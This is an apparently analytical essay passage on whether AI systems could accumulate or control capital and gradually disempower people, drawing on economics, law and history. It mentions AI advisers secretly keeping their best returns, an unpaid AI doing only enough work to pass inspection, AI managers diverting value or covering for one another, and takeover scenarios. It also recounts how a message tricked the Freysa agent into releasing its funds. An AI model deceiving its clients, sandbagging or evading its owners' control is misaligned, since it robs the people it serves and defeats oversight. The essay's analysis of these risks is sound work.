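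A fixed cost of living, such as the cost of food, takes a smaller fraction of people's wealth as that wealth grows, so it can lower the human share only so far. Someone with $1 million who earns 10 per cent and spends $50,000 a year will eventually have about half as much as an identical investor who spends nothing, and the ratio will then level off. If all human wealth followed that pattern, the human share would drop from 99 to about 98 per cent and stay there. It would keep falling only if people spent more as they grew richer, which they usually do.

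However, a fixed cost ruins people who start with little. A person with $400,000, no wages, and the same return and spending would run out of money after 16 years.

AI systems would have expenses too, such as electricity and computer chips. The electricity and chips an AI system uses for its investment work are a cost of earning the return, like a fund manager's office. If it ran extra copies of itself because it valued their existence, that would be consumption, and its wealth would grow more slowly. The blogger thezvi writes in *Dos Capital* that AI systems don't consume in the usual sense. That may be true of many of them, but being software doesn't make an AI system save its money. One built to spend its money on curing malaria, for example, might spend all of it in a year.

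Differences in returns can also create a gap. Piketty found that large American university endowments earned higher returns than small ones between 1980 and 2010, and argued that this was because they could hire better managers and invest in more kinds of asset. Some of the best investments are also closed to small investors. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and that much of the new wealth from AI is in such firms. Restricted access currently gives rich people an advantage over other people, but it would widen the gap between AI systems and people only if AI systems had access to investments that human investors did not.

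A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author predicts this in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital that no index fund holds yet, and AI systems would know about them first. But an AI system can also invest this way for a client, who then gets the return. The danger is that an adviser keeps its best ideas for itself, and customers may not notice. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people rated deals by a weaker agent as highly as those by a stronger one. If an adviser earned 10 per cent on its own account and 9 per cent for its clients, the 1-point gap would be enough to take half of all wealth in 460 years.

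### Patience, accuracy and risk

Economists studied this kind of selection long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society whose members differ in how heavily they discount the future would end up divided in two, with the thrifty enjoying as much as they could want and everyone else at subsistence level. In the simplest versions of his model, the most patient people end up owning all the capital. This happens even if impatient people make no mistakes, because they choose to have more now rather than later.

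Markets select for accurate beliefs and suitable risk-taking as well as patience. Suppose that investors can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. An investor who stakes a fifth of their wealth on heads each time will grow richer by about 2 per cent per toss in the long run. A second, who wrongly thinks the coin is fair, doesn't bet and falls behind the first at that rate. A third, who knows the odds but stakes half of their wealth each time, will lose about 3 per cent per toss in the long run, because the losses wipe out more than the wins bring in.

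In 2006 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out when markets select for accurate beliefs. They assumed that the markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible event, and that total output does not grow without limit. Each trader then has a survival index:

survival index = ln *β* − *D*

Here *β* is the value a trader puts on a unit of satisfaction next year compared with one now, so a more patient trader has a higher *β*. *D* measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth and is zero if they are exactly right. If a trader's index is below the highest in the market, their share of consumption eventually shrinks towards zero. When everyone is equally patient, the traders with the most accurate beliefs have the highest index. But a trader can make up for poor forecasts by being more patient. In the coin example, the mistaken investor's *D* is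 about 0.02, so with one toss a year they could survive alongside the accurate one by discounting the future about 2 percentage points less.

The result depends on the assumptions. Blume and Easley showed that if markets are incomplete, traders with worse beliefs can drive out those with better ones, for example because they are too pessimistic and so save more. In an economy that keeps growing, which is what most people expect from AI, survival also depends on how willing traders are to postpone consumption.

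Risk-taking also matters when saving rates are fixed. The investor who staked a fifth followed the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel explain that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. They expect future wealth to belong to those who start out richest, save the most, invest in this way and can commit themselves and their heirs to doing so.

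None of these traits has anything to do with serving people. An AI agent spreads among customers if they like it, but a fortune grows if its owner saves and invests well. AI systems may find it easier than people to commit to a policy for centuries, since they don't have heirs who might squander the money. If many AI systems held wealth, the thriftiest would come to own most of it, so the average saving rate of AI-held wealth would rise even if no system changed its habits.

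The same selection works on human wealth. Suppose AI systems own 1 unit out of 100 and people own 99, of which 1 is in a family trust that saves as much and invests as well as the AI systems. The other 98 units grow more slowly and shrink to almost nothing as a share of the total. But the trust keeps pace, so the human share eventually settles at half. A few very patient people could therefore keep the human share of wealth from approaching zero. They would have to forgo most of the consumption their wealth could buy, and the rest of humanity would own almost none of the total.

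### When the gap is zero

Shares of wealth stop changing when both sides' wealth grows at the same rate. Trammell and Patel list four conditions under which this would happen among people: equal tax rates, equal saving rates, equal returns and no shocks to wealth. The same conditions would hold shares constant between people and AI systems, provided neither side adds to its wealth from other income. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the argument for equal returns is that everyone would have access to roughly equally good AI investment advisers. The distribution of wealth would then stay as it was at the start of the AI era.

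But another example in the same essay shows that equal advice is not enough. Suppose everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment will have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all will have only the next $50,000. At such returns, a small difference in saving affects wealth more than almost any difference in skill.

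The conditions need not all hold, because differences can cancel out. If AI systems earned a return 3 percentage points higher than people did, but also spent 3 percentage points more of their wealth each year on their own projects, the gap would be zero. A 3 per cent annual tax only on AI-held wealth would have the same effect, if a government could collect it. The gap could also be negative, and AI systems' share of total wealth would then shrink.

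Thezvi objects that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that people will remain the main owners of capital. If AI systems are allowed to own property, he argues, the best returns will go to the systems instructed to seek them, and those systems will end up with all the capital. The share equation supports this only if the gap stays positive and no human wealth keeps up. The gap also has no effect until AI systems earn, receive or take some wealth that they can keep, because zero wealth stays zero at any growth rate.

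## Could AI systems come to own or control capital?

It isn't obvious how AI systems would acquire wealth of their own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an AI Alignment Forum essay responding to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people may stop earning wages but asks why the income wouldn't go to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition rewards an AI system for making money, not for keeping it. Suppose two investors each let an AI system trade all day without supervision. The first collects the profits every evening, and the second lets the system keep them. The systems trade equally well, but only the first investor gets richer.

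The essay describes two ways people could still lose ownership or control of capital. First, AI systems might gain property rights and save what they earn. This would create AI-owned capital, meaning assets legally owned by an AI system or by an entity with no human beneficiary. Second, capital might become AI-controlled, meaning that people legally own it but AI systems decide how to use it, and those systems might serve the owners badly.

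### What the law allows

In American law, only a legal person can own property, sign a contract or sue. Human beings and companies are legal persons and AI systems are not. Some states have passed laws to keep it that way, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee passed one in April 2026, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. As introduced, the Tennessee bill defined "person" to include a corporation but not AI, software or any type of machine. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts related bills in twelve states since 2022, of which these four had passed.

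An Ohio bill would go further by explicitly barring AI systems from owning property and from holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a personhood bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the state enacted hardly any AI regulation that year (HPPR 2026, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*). In September, a Kentucky legislator also announced a personhood bill (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

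Few of these legislators seem to have considered who will own the economy. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Washington's bill was introduced after voters in one city gave a river legal rights, and that it put AI on a list with the weather and astronomical objects. Other sponsors wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. Legislatures can repeal these laws, so the article overstates their strength when it argues that they close the question permanently because they have no expiry dates. An opponent of Utah's law has also challenged it in court, and the case was still pending in June.

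Concern about liability could eventually push the law the other way. Kaste (2026), in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*, reports that some legal scholars think it may soon be necessary to pursue the AI system itself as well as the company that made it. An AI system can pay damages only if it has assets.

### Companies without human members

A law that denies legal personhood to software doesn't necessarily stop software from running a company, which is already a legal person. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone might use a company to give a program something close to ownership. The founder sets up a limited liability company and writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever the program decides. The founder then resigns, leaving the company with no members. State laws normally dissolve such a company after a few months,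 but Bayern argued that the agreement could override that rule. Other lawyers doubt that a court would agree.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued in 2018 that such entities would be hard to prevent because states compete for company registration fees and have little reason to ask who controls the companies. He expected criminals to be early users, since nobody can imprison an algorithm.

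Some kinds of company must still have human managers. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human. But Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members can govern them through software, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs*. Tennessee registers these organisations even though it refuses to treat software as a person.

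Bayern's scheme also requires a founder willing to give money away permanently. An ordinary investor has no reason to do this, which is the essay's point about competition. A criminal might do it, or someone attached to an AI system who wanted to leave it an inheritance. The essay suggests that AI systems might acquire property because people come to empathise with them. Such gifts would probably be small at first, though their initial size would matter less if the growth gap were large.

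### Agents with wallets

An AI agent can have access to money without any legal right to it. Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, and a program can store a key. Two cases from 2024 attracted a lot of attention.

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, set up to post on social media. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later someone created a cryptocurrency based on one of the chatbot's running jokes, and people sent some of the coins to the chatbot's wallet. The chatbot promoted the currency, the price rose sharply, and the chatbot's holdings were soon worth over $1 million on paper. Ayrey controlled the wallet, so the chatbot could not spend the money without him, though journalists called it the first AI millionaire.

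Freysa, an agent built as a game, had more power over its funds. Its developers instructed it never to release the money in its wallet and charged the public a fee for each message trying to persuade it to do so. Most of the fees went into the prize. The 482nd message convinced Freysa that its function for sending money was really for receiving it, and it transferred about $47,000 to the player. In practice, anyone who could persuade the agent could move the money. Newer models are harder to fool, but an agent will not accumulate much capital if strangers can persuade it to give its money away.

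Neither agent earned a living. Truth Terminal depended on gifts and speculation, and Freysa's money came from people who paid to try to win it. To build up capital without a human sponsor, an agent would have to earn more than it cost to run and find suppliers of computing power willing to sell to it.

### The case for paying AI systems

Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AI systems own property and enforce contracts. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that an AI system that has goals in conflict with ours and expects us to shut it down has a reason to attack first, and that we have a similar reason to shut it down before it attacks. If both sides could trade and keep the proceeds, each would have something to lose from a fight. Their later paper, *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing*, makes an economic case for these rights.

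The argument that competition will leave AI systems without property fails if they work better when paid. Suppose an AI system that receives nothing does only enough work to pass inspection and earns its owner $100 a day. If it may spend a tenth of the revenue on its own projects, it works harder and brings in $120. The AI system then gets $12 a day and the owner keeps $108, which is $8 more than before, so owners who pay will outcompete those who don't.

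Paying an AI system to do its best makes sense only if the system has goals that its owner doesn't share and that money would advance. A system that wanted only what its owner wanted would do its best without pay. Whether AI systems would earn money this way therefore depends mainly on how well developers align them with their owners, and the owners with the least trustworthy systems would have the most reason to pay.

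Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a type of company that people would own and AI systems would run. They start from the problem of working out which AI system did what. For example, a request to speed up someone's internet connection might set off many agents from several developers, and some of those agents might break into a neighbour's network and then cease to exist. A court would need to know which person was responsible, and any penalty aimed at the agents would have to reach the ones that shared the goal that led to the break-in.

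Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a company with a human owner and an AI manager that could own property, make contracts and appear in court. The owner would give the manager a digital certificate, and no act would count as the company's without it. The manager could pass on limited powers, such as letting one agent read emails and another spend up to $100. Trading partners could check each agent's authority in a public registry. Registration would eventually be compulsory for AI systems that take significant actions in public, because fraudsters and their customers would otherwise avoid it.

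Arbel and colleagues expect selection to account for much of why AI-run companies would pursue consistent goals and respond predictably to fines. If an AI manager carelessly gave power to agents with different goals, those agents would squander the company's money and computing power, and over time such companies would go bankrupt. But the survivors' goals need not be their owners' goals. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the company if the AI system had other plans for them. If the company was doing well, the owner might instead let the AI system use some of the assets for its own ends, as a form of salary. People would still legally own everything, but the AI system would in effect be spending some of it.

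Arbel and colleagues also consider the objection that A-corps would hasten the disempowerment of humanity. They reply that someone will receive the profits from automation, and without A-corps it could easily be the few companies that develop the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, possibly with less harm to the economy than taxes on people cause, because an AI system may have no leisure to choose over work. Voters could keep A-corps out of critical sectors or limit their size until they had a good record. This reply addresses inequality better than it addresses loss of control, because the taxes and limits would work only if governments could still enforce them against companies that ran much of the economy.

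### Would AI systems have anything left to save?

Even if AI systems were allowed to keep their wages, those wages might be too low for them to save much. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that when workers earn more than they need to survive, their numbers grow until competition pushes pay back down to subsistence. Human populations take decades to grow, but a company can copy an AI system as soon as it has a computer to run the copy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore suggests that AI wages could fall to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving AI income small compared with people's income from capital.

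Suppose firms pay $10 an hour for a task, and a copy of an AI system can do it for $1 an hour in running costs. Whoever controls the weights can profit by running more copies until the pay falls to about $1, when each copy's earnings only cover its running costs. If computer chips are scarce, the number of copies can't grow as fast, but the copies will bid against each other for chips. This pushes the rent for the chips towards $10 an hour, and the extra rent goes to the chips' owner, who is probably human.

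The argument is weaker for an AI system that controls its own weights. It could refuse to be copied and keep charging $10 until a rival learned to do the same work. An unusually efficient system that ran on 95 cents an hour could save 5 cents while its competitors saved nothing. The essay's fallback is a tax of more than half on AI systems' earnings, which again relies on a government able to collect it.

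The subsistence argument protects only people who own capital, since human workers would have to compete with the cheap copies.

### Control without title

In response to the fear that AI systems will come to own capital, the essay argues that an owner can compete by letting AI systems make money without oversight. But that owner then has only legal title and whatever money the AI system chooses to pay out.

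Economists have worried for nearly a century about human managers controlling capital they don't own. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They concluded that managers controlled 44 per cent of these companies, which held 58 per cent of the group's total wealth, because ownership was too scattered for any shareholder to challenge them. A person with a few shares in a railway could sell them but had no real say in how it was run.

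Even so, shareholders did well over the following century. Managers wasted some of the shareholders' money, but they also feared takeovers, needed to raise capital and often owned shares themselves. Owners can therefore keep most of their income without controlling the company, provided that someone can spot bad management and gains from replacing it. If AI systems managed a company, audited its accounts and advised its shareholders, they might all miss the same faults, or cover for one another.

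Who controls capital affects selection even when the owner gets a good return. Suppose a woman owns a $100,000 fund that an AI system manages. The fund earns $10,000 a year, and the system pays her $4,000 and reinvests $6,000. She owns the whole fund, so the human share of its income is 100 per cent, but she directs only the $4,000 she spends. The system decides which firms and other agents get the $6,000. Her ownership does little to encourage those that serve people unless the system favours them.

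In a reply under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit compares such owners to the British monarch. Officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the revenue, but today's king can do neither. Another reader objects that kings didn't lose power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. On that reading, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover followed by surrenders than a slow loss of control.

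The disagreement is about whom the AI systems serve. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution, so that the people nominally in charge approve whatever the institution needs. The essay's objection is that those people would presumably notice and change the systems' goals. This objection is reasonable for a few presidents and chief executives with honest AI advisers. It is less convincing for millions of small shareholders, since each has little influence and most would have to rely on advisers they can't check.

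The essay also describes a worse case, in which the only AI systems good enough to compete divert over 99 per cent of the value they create to their own ends and pass on the rest. An owner who refused to use one would fall behind the owners who did. Competition could then favour AI control, though not AI ownership. According to the essay, AI systems probably would not stay this badly aligned for long, since people could put millions of them to work on the problem.

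### What happened to the landed aristocracy

In an interview published by Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, compares humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

Human owners could repeat this failure if the most valuable assets of an automated economy are of a kind that nobody owns yet, as factories once were, and owners of old assets are slow to switch. Founders and managers also know far more about their new firms than investors do, so they can keep much of the gain. If AI systems held those roles, they might keep some of the new wealth.

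How much this matters depends on the size of the leak. Suppose people own everything at first, but a fixed share of the growth in their wealth leaks to AI systems, which keep all the growth on what they own. With a 1 per cent leak, the human share of wealth falls by half a per cent each time the economy doubles, and takes 138 doublings to reach half. With a 10 per cent leak it takes about 14 doublings, and with a 50 per cent leak fewer than three. If the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, a 1 per cent leak would take over 3,000 years to halve the human share. At 30 per cent growth, a 10 per cent leak would halve it in about 36 years.

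The aristocrats themselves declined slowly. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880, a century after James Watt's steam engine. Some had profited from industry. The Duke of Bridgewater, for example, built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his mines to Manchester.

More importantly, the aristocrats lost ground to industrialists who wanted the money for themselves and had the legal right to keep it. An AI system that faithfully served a duke would have told him to sell some farms and buy shares in a mill, and it would have handed over the dividends. If all human owners had such stewards, the new wealth would go to those owners instead of to an independent class of industrialists. One owner could still lose to another with better assets or a better steward, but that would concentrate wealth among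 people without reducing the human share.

The comparison is therefore strongest for AI systems that have interests of their own or the right to keep what they earn. It also applies if the stewards are loyal but the law bars their clients from the best investments. One participant in the discussion of the essay pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, however good the advice they received.

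### The end of the samurai stipends

Japan's samurai lost their income much faster than England's landowners did. Their case shows what can happen to people who live on payments that a state no longer has a reason to make. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, samurai received hereditary stipends, usually measured in rice, from the lords they served. In return they owed military and administrative service, although by the nineteenth century the country had been at peace for over two hundred years.

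After the new Meiji government abolished the lords' domains in 1871, it had to pay the samurai stipends itself, which took up roughly a third of its budget. In 1873 it introduced conscription, so it no longer needed a hereditary class of soldiers. It first taxed the stipends and offered samurai a lump sum to give them up. In 1876 it made the exchange compulsory, replacing the stipends with about 174 million yen of government bonds for some 313,000 recipients.

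Most lower-ranking samurai received bonds that were worth a little over 400 yen on average and paid 7 per cent interest. That came to about 29 yen a year, or 8 sen a day (a yen is 100 sen), when a labourer in Tokyo could earn around 24 sen a day. Some samurai rebelled, most seriously in Satsuma in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them. The government printed money to pay for the war, the price of rice roughly doubled by 1880, and the bonds lost much of their value. Many samurai sold theirs or lost the money in businesses they didn't know how to run. The former lords, who had received far larger bonds, pooled many of them to found a bank that helped finance Japan's railways.

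Many of the officials who abolished the samurai's stipends were samurai themselves, but they were running a state that needed money and had found cheaper soldiers. This supports Kulveit's warning that property depends on a state willing to enforce it, and that people who live entirely on capital depend on the state even more than workers do. The samurai's position was closer to that of people living on state benefits than to that of shareholders, because stipends were government spending, which a government can cut without seizing anything. Loyal AI stewards would have no motive of their own to cut such payments, but they might do it on the orders of whoever controlled the government.

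## Can an economy grow without human consumers?

Some argue that an economy that made people poor would soon destroy itself, because companies need customers.

A single company has little reason to keep workers just to protect its sales. Suppose a company replaces 100 workers and saves $5 million a year in wages. The workers had spent that money with thousands of shops, landlords and energy suppliers, so the company loses almost none of its sales. Each company can gain by automating, even if they all lose customers when they all do it. The need for customers therefore won't stop automation, though sales could still collapse afterwards.

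Sales need not collapse, because investment is also part of final demand. If the $5 million becomes profit and the owners spend it on robots for a second factory, total spending stays the same, but robot makers get the money instead of grocers. An analysis on Marginal Revolution suggests that spending on AI has supported American investment while tariffs and uncertainty weakened other kinds of investment. But the companies building data centres expect someone to pay for AI eventually. It is less obvious that investment could continue if no consumers would ever buy what it helps produce.

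### Machines that build machines

A hypothetical economy has one product, a machine that can either build more machines or entertain people at home. Each year, a machine at work builds 0.30 of a machine, and 5 per cent of the working machines wear out. If the owners reinvest a share *s* of the output, the number of working machines grows at a yearly rate of 0.30*s* − 0.05. The table shows what happens if they start with 100 working machines.

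| Share of output reinvested | Yearly growth | Machines for people in the first year | Machines for people 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixth | 0% | 25 | 25 |
| Half | 10% | 15 | 101 |
| 90% | 22% | 3 | 160 |
| All | 25% | 0 | 0 |

The economy grows faster when people consume less, and fastest when it reinvests everything and never supplies them with any machines. Saving more can still benefit people in the end, since after 16 years an economy that reinvests 90 per cent supplies them with more machines than one that reinvests half.

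The owners of 100 machines make a profit of 25 machines a year after replacing those that wear out, so their profit rate is 25 per cent. The growth rate equals the profit rate multiplied by the share of profit that owners save. Owners who reinvest half of the output save 10 of their 25 machines of profit, or 40 per cent, so growth is 0.25 × 0.40, or 10 per cent a year. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* derives the same rule for a much more general model.

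### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

Marxist economists argued over a century ago about whether a real economy could grow like this. Marx had partly blamed economic crises on workers' limited ability to buy. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, disagreed. He argued that if industries grew in the right proportions, total demand could rise even while consumption fell, because the producers of machines and materials would buy from one another.

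Tugan-Baranovsky took this to its limit in a thought experiment that Bukharin (1925) quotes at length in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*. Machines replace every worker but one, who keeps them all running. If the capitalists also restrict their own consumption, industry can use each year's coal and iron to produce more coal and iron until the minerals run out. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that this might sound like utter nonsense but insisted that it was true.

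Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik, rejected the idea, agreeing only that it sounded like nonsense. He argued that in practice industry uses coal and iron to build machines that make goods such as cloth, so more machinery eventually means more cloth. If coal and iron were used only to produce more coal and iron, he argued, the last worker might as well "spit at the ceiling all day long".

In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Luxemburg had also attacked Tugan-Baranovsky for describing production without a purpose. In his scheme, workers make machines and food so that more workers can make more machines and food the following year. She replied that such growth could continue on paper, but that real capitalists would need buyers for the extra goods. She thought they could find enough buyers only outside the capitalist economy, for example among peasants.

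Tugan-Baranovsky's main evidence was that heavy industry was growing faster than consumer industries. Luxemburg pointed out that this would also happen in a socialist economy devoted entirely to human needs, because as technology improves, more work goes into making machines and less into the final product. She quotes the socialist theorist Karl Kautsky, who observed that peasants once grew flax and made their own linen from it, whereas hundreds of businesses might now contribute to one shirt. A boom in data centres is similarly weak evidence that an economy has stopped serving people.

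In *The Problem of Effective Demand with Tugan-Baranovsky and Rosa Luxemburg*, the Polish economist Kalecki (1967) argued that each of them had made a mistake. Capitalists invest separately, and will produce coal as readily as bread if it is profitable. Luxemburg wrote as if they decided together whether to invest, and so would stop once they saw no final market. Tugan-Baranovsky showed that growth without consumers was possible, but didn't explain why capitalists would keep investing enough to buy everything the economy could produce.

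### Human consumption as an input

The mathematician von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, worked out how fast an economy can grow when goods are made from one another. His model, which he first presented at Princeton in 1932, has many goods and many processes. In one year, process *i* uses up an amount *a*~ij~ of good *j* and produces an amount *b*~ij~. If *x*~i~ is the scale of each process, the whole economy can grow by a factor *α* each year as long as, for every good *j*,

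*α* Σ~i~ *a*~ij~*x*~i~ ≤ Σ~i~ *b*~ij~*x*~i~

This means that production must supply enough of every good for next year's larger inputs. If *y*~j~ is the price of each good and *β* is one plus the interest rate, then for every process *i*,

*β* Σ~j~ *a*~ij~*y*~j~ ≥ Σ~j~ *b*~ij~*y*~j~

so no process earns more than its costs plus interest. Loss-making processes shut down, and goods in surplus have a price of zero. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists and that *α* equals *β*, which means that the available technology fixes both the growth rate and the interest rate. In the one-product economy, each machine becomes 1.25 machines in a year, so both factors are 1.25. This is the case in which people get nothing.

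People in von Neumann's model consume only what they need in order to work, and owners reinvest everything else. *Introducing Formalism in Economics* compares these workers to draft animals. If robots could do the same work at lower cost, every process that needed workers would make a loss and shut down. No process would use food, so the price of food would fall to zero and farming would stop too.

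Von Neumann excluded other consumption to isolate how goods produce one another, not as a prediction. He also assumed unlimited labour and natural resources. If owners consume part of their profits, the economy grows more slowly but doesn't collapse.

### Companies that trade only with each other

In the 2016 Slate Star Codex blog post *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagined how a modern economy might reach a similar state. At first, a company makes batteries for electric cars, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football. The company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, and each change raises its profits. Later, an automated investment fund owns the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Such an economy could build mines, railways and even spaceships that serve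 no human purpose.

Alexander's simplest example has two companies. One uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. If each robot mines enough steel for 1.5 new robots before it wears out, the number of robots grows by half with every round. Alexander was unsure whether anything so self-contained could arise in a real economy. The nearest real case he found was a pair of pricing algorithms that produced no goods but kept reacting to each other until a book on fly genetics cost over $20 million.

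*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives competition a larger role. In AI researcher Critch's story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other and form a "production web" that no longer needs outside supplies. At first people receive plenty of cheap goods, so regulators find it hard to show any harm. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't. Critch argues that it hardly matters whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, because competitive pressure leads to the same result.

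This story is weakest on the companies' goals, which Critch describes loosely as maximising production. A manager that served its shareholders would pay dividends when they asked and would not poison their air. The story therefore works only if the managers' goals have drifted from the owners', or if boards have stopped supervising them because supervision slows the company down.

Competition alone would not force companies to abandon people quickly. In the one-product economy, owners who give people 1 per cent of output grow by 24.7 per cent a year instead of 25. Rivals who started at the same size and gave people nothing would need over 900 years to become ten times as large as them. Serving people could slow growth much more if it meant keeping farmland out of industrial use or waiting for a human board to approve every deal.

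*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), a collection of scenarios in which nearly everyone dies, includes one in which robots become the main consumers and producers. They gain legal rights and join the workforce in 2030 as independent persons. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, so landowners cover the fields with them, and most people starve. The scenario is meant as a possibility to avoid. It would require the law to let AI systems own what they earn. The robots have pledged their earnings to charity, and Critch and Tsimerman don't explain how they still become the main consumers. Those charities would also have an obvious reason to help the people who are starving.

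### Would anyone start it, and could they stop?

An economy could in principle grow without human consumers if machines could make everything that machines need, at least until resources ran out. They can't yet, because mines and chip factories still need human workers, who are also consumers. Even if machines could do this, such an economy might not come about, and the best reason for doubt is that someone would have to pay for machines to produce goods for other machines.

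Human owners mostly invest to consume later. A couple may reinvest 90 per cent of their income for twenty years because they want to retire early or leave something to their children. Once they have enough, they can spend their dividends, and some of the orders that went to robot makers will go to hotels and builders. Alexander answers his own story in a similar way. The first companies sold to people, later ones sold to those companies, and however many funds own one another, people should be the ultimate shareholders. Nobody has any reason to finance a loop that serves no one, so he thinks it could arise only by accident.

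This reply is strong as long as owners want to stop reinvesting and are able to. But high returns encourage waiting. At 25 per cent a year, an owner who starts with one machine and reinvests all the returns has more than nine after ten years, and then faces the same choice again. Old age limits how long a person can wait, but foundations and family trusts can save for centuries. Some people also value owning a large company more than anything they could buy with it.

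Owners may also lack the power to stop if AI systems control the capital and decide what to pay out. Even with full control, owners could not all turn their wealth into consumption at once. One owner can sell shares to another, but together they can consume only what the economy is equipped to produce. If nearly all the factories make mining robots, it may take years to convert them to making anything people want.

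The growth rate doesn't show who directs the investment. An economy that reinvests 90 per cent of its output grows by 22 per cent a year whether human owners fund projects they expect to provide homes and medicine later or AI managers fund whatever enlarges their own companies. People consume the other 10 per cent either way, but they have much more influence over which agents spread when they also choose the projects.

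### When less human spending causes a slump

A fall in human spending causes a slump if no other spending replaces it. Suppose people spend $70 on consumption and companies spend $30 on investment, for total sales of $100. Wages then fall, and people cut their consumption to $60. If companies raise their investment to $40, total sales remain at $100, and the economy produces fewer restaurant meals and more robots. If investment stays at $30, sales fall to $90, and companies with unsold goods lay off workers and cancel orders.

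The second outcome is more likely at first, because most companies invest to supply customers who are now spending less. Kalecki shows how such a fall can lead to further falls. In his example, capital grows by 4 per cent a year and 3 per cent of it wears out, so capitalists have to invest 7 per cent of its value every year. If they decide to invest only 6 per cent, investment falls by a seventh. Workers and capitalists then have less to spend, until profits and wages have also fallen by a seventh relative to capital. Factories stand partly idle, and capitalists no longer want to invest even 6 per cent. Kalecki saw no reason for growth to recover by itself, though new inventions could revive it by giving companies that invest now an advantage over those that invested earlier.

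An economy with few human consumers would be especially exposed to such changes of mind. If investment made up 90 per cent of spending, a one-seventh fall in investment would directly remove 13 per cent of all sales, compared with about 4 per cent if investment made up 30 per cent. AI systems might be better than people at preventing such falls. Kalecki remarked that if capitalists invested as a class, they might do so just as Tugan-Baranovsky described. Companies run by copies of the same AI system might coordinate their investment closely enough to keep buying each other's output.

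Governments can also make up for missing consumer demand by buying things that people don't consume. Kalecki thought that orders for weapons did this in the United States in the 1960s. Such spending adds to demand if the government borrows the money or taxes profits, but a tax on workers would reduce their own spending by as much as the government spent.

A gradual loss of wages need not cause a lasting slump. American companies have still found buyers as labour's share of income has fallen, partly because the people who received the profits spent or invested them. A sudden loss would be more dangerous. If wages fell by a tenth in a year, shops would cancel orders long before anyone could build enough robot factories to replace the lost demand. Once the factories were running, sales might recover completely, but the people who had lost their wages would be no better able to buy anything.

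## Would AI agents still serve people who are a small part of demand?

If people made only 1 per cent of all purchases, companies might keep selling them everything they could pay for, or might stop dealing with them altogether. That depends on what it costs to serve people and on how much AI systems compete with them for the same scarce goods.

Small groups with money, such as buyers of left-handed guitars or gluten-free bread, usually get good service because a market only has to cover its own costs. Humanity as a whole could become such a group, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If people's income grew by 5 per cent a year while total spending grew by 20 per cent, after twenty years their income would be 2.7 times as high, but their share of spending would have fallen from nearly 100 per cent to about 7 per cent.

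But businesses can also keep serving a minority almost everywhere for years and then stop. In 2017, 97 per cent of Swedish retailers still took cash, although customers used it for only 18 per cent of transactions, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). About half of the retailers surveyed expected to stop accepting it by 2025. TechCentral reports that by the end of 2022 cash had fallen to 8 per cent of business payments, and that handling so little of it was effectively unprofitable.

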